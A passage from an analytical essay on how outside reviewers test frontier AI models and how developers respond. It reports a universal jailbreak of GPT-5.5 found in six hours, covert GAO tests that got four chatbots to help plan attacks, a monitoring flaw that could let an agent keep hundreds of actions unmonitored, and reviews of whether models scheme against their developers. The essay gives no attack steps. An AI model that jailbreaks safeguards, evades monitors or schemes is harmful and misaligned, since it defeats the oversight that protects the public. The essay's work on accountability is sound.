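Using the developers' own frameworks to define a hazard is fair to the companies, since they have already agreed that such hazards are a concern. The rule for what counts as a response is much stricter and requires a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A statement that the company takes the finding seriously does not count, nor does a fix that doesn't mention who found the problem. The rule also seems to exclude cases where a company investigates a finding and correctly rejects it.

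The 86% measures what companies reported, which may be quite different from what they did. If they had acted on half of the 154 findings without reporting it, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%, but the study's results would be the same as if they had ignored all 154. Companies can have innocent reasons for reporting nothing, such as having replaced the faulty model or having already known about the flaw. They also had less than four months to respond to findings published in August 2026 before the study appeared.

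The count can also make companies look better than they are. It includes reported fixes even if nobody has checked that they work, and it leaves out any finding that a developer persuaded an evaluator not to publish.

Still, the missing record is weak evidence of inaction. A company can write "we changed this filter after the institute's test" without helping an attacker, and it would look good for doing so. If companies were fixing most of these problems, some of them would probably have said so more often. Casper and his co-authors conclude that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently, in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify.

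Governments haven't made up for this. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

### Six hours with GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows why a reported fix may leave much unresolved. The institute rated the model the most capable in the world on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI was offering a version to the public, so a lot depended on the safeguards meant to block dangerous requests from anyone it hadn't vetted.

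Transformer reported that experts at the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak. They had needed about ten hours with GPT-5.3-Codex two months earlier. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The institute could not properly test the final configuration.

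OpenAI responded to the finding and may have fixed the fault completely. Blocking "verified" jailbreaks, which somebody has already found, is necessary, but it gives little indication of how long a skilled attacker would need to find another. The institute could have estimated that time by attacking the repaired version for at least as long as it had attacked the old one. The attack would have taken less than a working day, although preparing it would have taken longer.

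OpenAI still released GPT-5.5 to the public with other protections, such as monitoring and account bans, which may well have been enough. The review probably made the model safer, since it found a flaw that OpenAI then tried to fix. But it gave the institute no power to decide whether the fix was good enough for release.

### Auditors who didn't need an invitation

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as ordinary customers might use them. Investigators tested two of the chatbots on a plot involving an explosive device and the other two on an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests, but investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

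The developers couldn't choose the testers, narrow the scope or approve the report. They could reply in writing, and the GAO answered their objections. Anthropic pointed out that the tests were done at one point in time, with too few trials for statistical significance, and the GAO agreed. Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots had helped more than an ordinary internet search would. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but hadn't made one. Exchanges like this can help readers judge how far to discount the original finding.

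The weakness of this approach is that it audits products already on sale, so it can embarrass a company into improving its next product but can't hold back the release it examines. The GAO's report came out on 18 November, about half a year after the tests, and Google could fairly reply that the auditors had used earlier models. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that the GAO's report doesn't independently verify this.

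### Working inside the company

Embedded assessment could solve the timing problem, because evaluators who already work inside a company can examine a model before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees who do comparable work. The paper also recommends some of the follow-up that Casper, one of its co-authors, found missing in his Belfer study.

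METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026 at Anthropic, where it found several previously unknown weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Two short engagements at OpenAI followed in the summer. On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

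| Engagement | What the evaluators examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March (one person, three weeks) | Monitoring of internal AI agents | Only part of the monitoring system |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August (one person each, three weeks) | Monitoring of internal AI agents | Public summary only; could not disclose redactions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August (six days on site) | The Hugging Face hack | Could not query the model involved or reach infrastructure data directly |
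| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Approved staff only; OpenAI may redact evidence |
| METR at OpenAI, agreed in November | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
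| Goodfire at OpenAI, agreed in November | The internal workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The new agreements give outside reviewers much more time. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI, while METR's pilot at Anthropic took less than one person-month. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack at first had only two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also says that Apollo, METR and the government's testing body CAISI lack the time and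 access for rigorous tests.

OpenAI describes the new access as deep, and in some respects it is. The company said in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models, depending on the assessment. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within the training run it examines.

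The evaluators still have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a fair reply to anyone who wanted full access immediately, but Altman's pledge didn't mention a gradual start.

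Mowshowitz raises a more serious objection in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the agreements, but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None would examine the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, unless they happened to come across it. The initial work concerns models in training and internal use, so it could influence decisions about using a model inside the company sooner than decisions about selling it. Of the work planned under the agreements, Transluce's second visit, for about eight weeks in early 2027, comes closest to dealing with public releases. OpenAI intends to tell Transluce then how evaluation results inform release decisions.

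The evaluators also differ in how much they depend on the company. METR takes no payment from AI developers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like a contract job, since it will monitor and debug training runs for OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a firm is awkwardly placed to criticise a client that has considered buying it. OpenAI could help readers by stating in each report who paid for the work.

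### What OpenAI may hold back

Press accounts of the Apollo agreement give different impressions of how much OpenAI can keep secret, mainly because separate terms restrict what Apollo can see and what it can publish.

Apollo may not see everything relevant. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article, adds that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it could be unfavourable. This limit is useful but hard to enforce, because almost anything about an unreleased model is intellectual property and Apollo can't easily judge the reason for withholding a document it hasn't read.

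Apollo announced that it will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. Under the announced terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

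METR and Redwood accepted worse terms in the summer. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring and published a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had done so, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether any problems had been left out. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

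Apollo has a further rule for anything it learns in conversation, such as an engineer mentioning that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, which may be impossible if the relevant logs are outside the agreed scope. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

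Some restrictions are reasonable, because evaluators could pass secrets to a company's rivals or leak details that help attackers. Charnock and colleagues accept a narrow right to redact, but would leave the evaluator in control of the text. They also think evaluators should get any additional information they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. Under this approach, Apollo would start with general access and the parties would argue about exceptions, whereas the agreement starts with four claims, certain models and a list of approved people.

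### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Outside evaluators working inside a company also depend on its staff to tell them where to look. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report on the Hugging Face hack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He doesn't say whether he thinks the dismissals were justified.

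All three have since criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and they argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he wrote that nobody had a good answer.

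Whether OpenAI treated the three fairly depends on what they shared and what the terms of the collaboration allowed. A company can't let every employee decide alone which secrets to give away, even to a trustworthy non-profit. The three also have an obvious grievance, which is a reason to check their account of the agreements against the published terms. The terms support their account of access to staff and internal messages.

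The dismissals could weaken later reviews even if they were fully justified. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with evaluators will probably be more careful about what they tell the next evaluators. Apollo's terms also require evaluators to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who approaches them and isn't on the approved list. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but this doesn't help an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing.

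California's SB 53 may not help either, because its whistleblower protection doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator. Other employment law might still apply.

OpenAI could protect most of its secrets by restricting what evaluators publish or take away, while letting them talk to any employee. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood's researchers used devices issued by OpenAI that never left the building, and company staff accompanied them on site. With controls like these, a conversation with an engineer the company hasn't approved is a fairly small security risk. The company could also promise in writing not to punish staff for answering an evaluator's questions in good faith. Without such a promise, evaluators will mostly hear from people the company is happy for them to meet.

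### What a reviewer has to be told

Even a reviewer with good access needs to know exactly what the developer claims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people learned this while examining Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

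The team praised the company for publishing an unusually clear argument. But the reviewers had to guess at, or do without, several things they needed:

- **The decision:** they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the argument when it decided to deploy the model, or had written it only as research.
- **The harm:** the paper did not define "severe harm", so they chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion and 100 to 1,000 deaths.
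- **The system:** it was unclear whether the claim covered the model alone or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it.
- **The setting:** "internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- **The expiry date:** the argument didn't say what behaviour would make it invalid, although the company was working to improve some of the abilities it relied on the model lacking.

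They also lacked any underlying analysis of hazards and risks that the company might have done.

Uncertainty about which decision an argument supports matters most here. If a developer publishes an argument without saying what depends on it, a reviewer can refute the argument and the company can reply that it released the model for other reasons. The developer could prevent this with one sentence stating which release the argument supports and what it would do if a reviewer refuted it. A similar problem arises when the argument doesn't define the system or the harm it covers, because the company can answer a criticism by saying that it meant a smaller system or a larger harm.

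### Terms that can hold up a release

OpenAI has been fairly open about the limited role it gives outside evaluators. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes their tests as "additional evidence" for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, and OpenAI's 2025 account of external testing says such tests help validate its claims and protect against blind spots. Both leave the final judgment to the company. Whether a review can do more than add evidence depends on a few terms that the developer and evaluator agree on in advance, or that a law sets.

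| Term | If the review can only comment | If it can alter the release |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Reviewers test an earlier version | Reviewers test what customers will get, with its final safeguards |
| Timing | The launch date stays fixed | The launch waits for the findings |
| Repairs | The developer reports that it fixed the fault | Reviewers attack the repaired version before launch |
| Reply | The developer may ignore a finding | The developer must accept or rebut each serious finding in writing before launch |
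| Recipient | The team that built the model, or its managers | Also a board committee or regulator that can stop the launch |
| Publication | Reviewers report later, with redactions | Reviewers may say before launch that a serious objection remains |

The UK institute's review of GPT-5.5 came early enough to expose a fault, but OpenAI didn't have to wait for a test of the repair. OpenAI also told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability they found that affected its live monitoring, including one that could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. Both organisations said they had not verified the patches. With OpenAI's rerun of the GAO's requests, there were three cases in 2026 in which OpenAI reported an improvement that the reviewers who had found the problem did not confirm. OpenAI may have been right each time, but a second test often takes less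 work than the first because the reviewers already know where to start.

A term can be useful without giving outsiders power over the release. A developer that must answer each serious finding in writing can still go ahead, but it has to give a reason that its board, a court or a journalist can later examine. Charnock and colleagues propose a follow-up report in which the company lists the recommendations it will adopt and then describes its progress. They would make a senior employee responsible for the response and send serious or unresolved concerns to the board. If other mechanisms failed, the worst concerns would go to a government body. Such reports would also fill much of the gap in the Belfer study's record, since they would connect each finding to the company's response.

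The earlier example of 1,000 models shows how much the developer's response to outside review matters. There, 40 dangerous models and 720 safe ones pass the developer's fixed procedure, so 5.3% of those that pass are dangerous. Suppose an outside reviewer then objects to half of those dangerous models and, by mistake, to 5% of the safe ones.

| What the developer does | Dangerous models released | Safe models released | Chance that a released model is dangerous |
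|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every objection | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Holds back one in seven of the models objected to | About 37 | About 715 | 4.9% |
| Holds back all of them | 20 | 684 | 2.8% |

The middle row uses a rate of one in seven, roughly the share of significant findings for which the Belfer researchers found a documented response. The row is only an illustration because, as far as anyone can tell, most of those responses were not decisions to hold back a model. If developers did hold back flagged models at that rate, a reviewer who caught half of the dangerous models would barely reduce the danger.

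Publishing a reviewer's objections helps even if the developer ignores them all. Readers who know which models the reviewer objected to can put the chance of danger at 36% for those models and 2.8% for the rest, rather than 5.3% for every model. Customers could then avoid the suspect models, and a hospital could prepare for them. A review that can only comment is therefore useful as evidence if people can read the comments in time.

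Outside review may sometimes also change a developer's conclusion. In November, Anthropic found that it had met its threshold for AI research, after METR had called this plausible. Anthropic gave other grounds for its finding, so METR's review may have had little influence, but the opposite conclusion would have been harder to defend with METR's calculation on the record.

Companies have some good reasons to refuse a reviewer a veto. Reviewers make mistakes, and in the example 36 of their 56 objections concern safe models. A developer that expects an unfavorable finding to block a launch may also give reviewers less access or hire a more lenient one. A short, automatic delay would avoid most of these problems. For example, a serious objection could postpone a launch by ten business days while the reviewer tests any repair and a board committee or regulator reads both sides' arguments. The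 reviewer couldn't extend the delay, and the developer couldn't shorten it. With GPT-5.5, such a delay would have given the institute time to set up the final version and attack it for another six hours.
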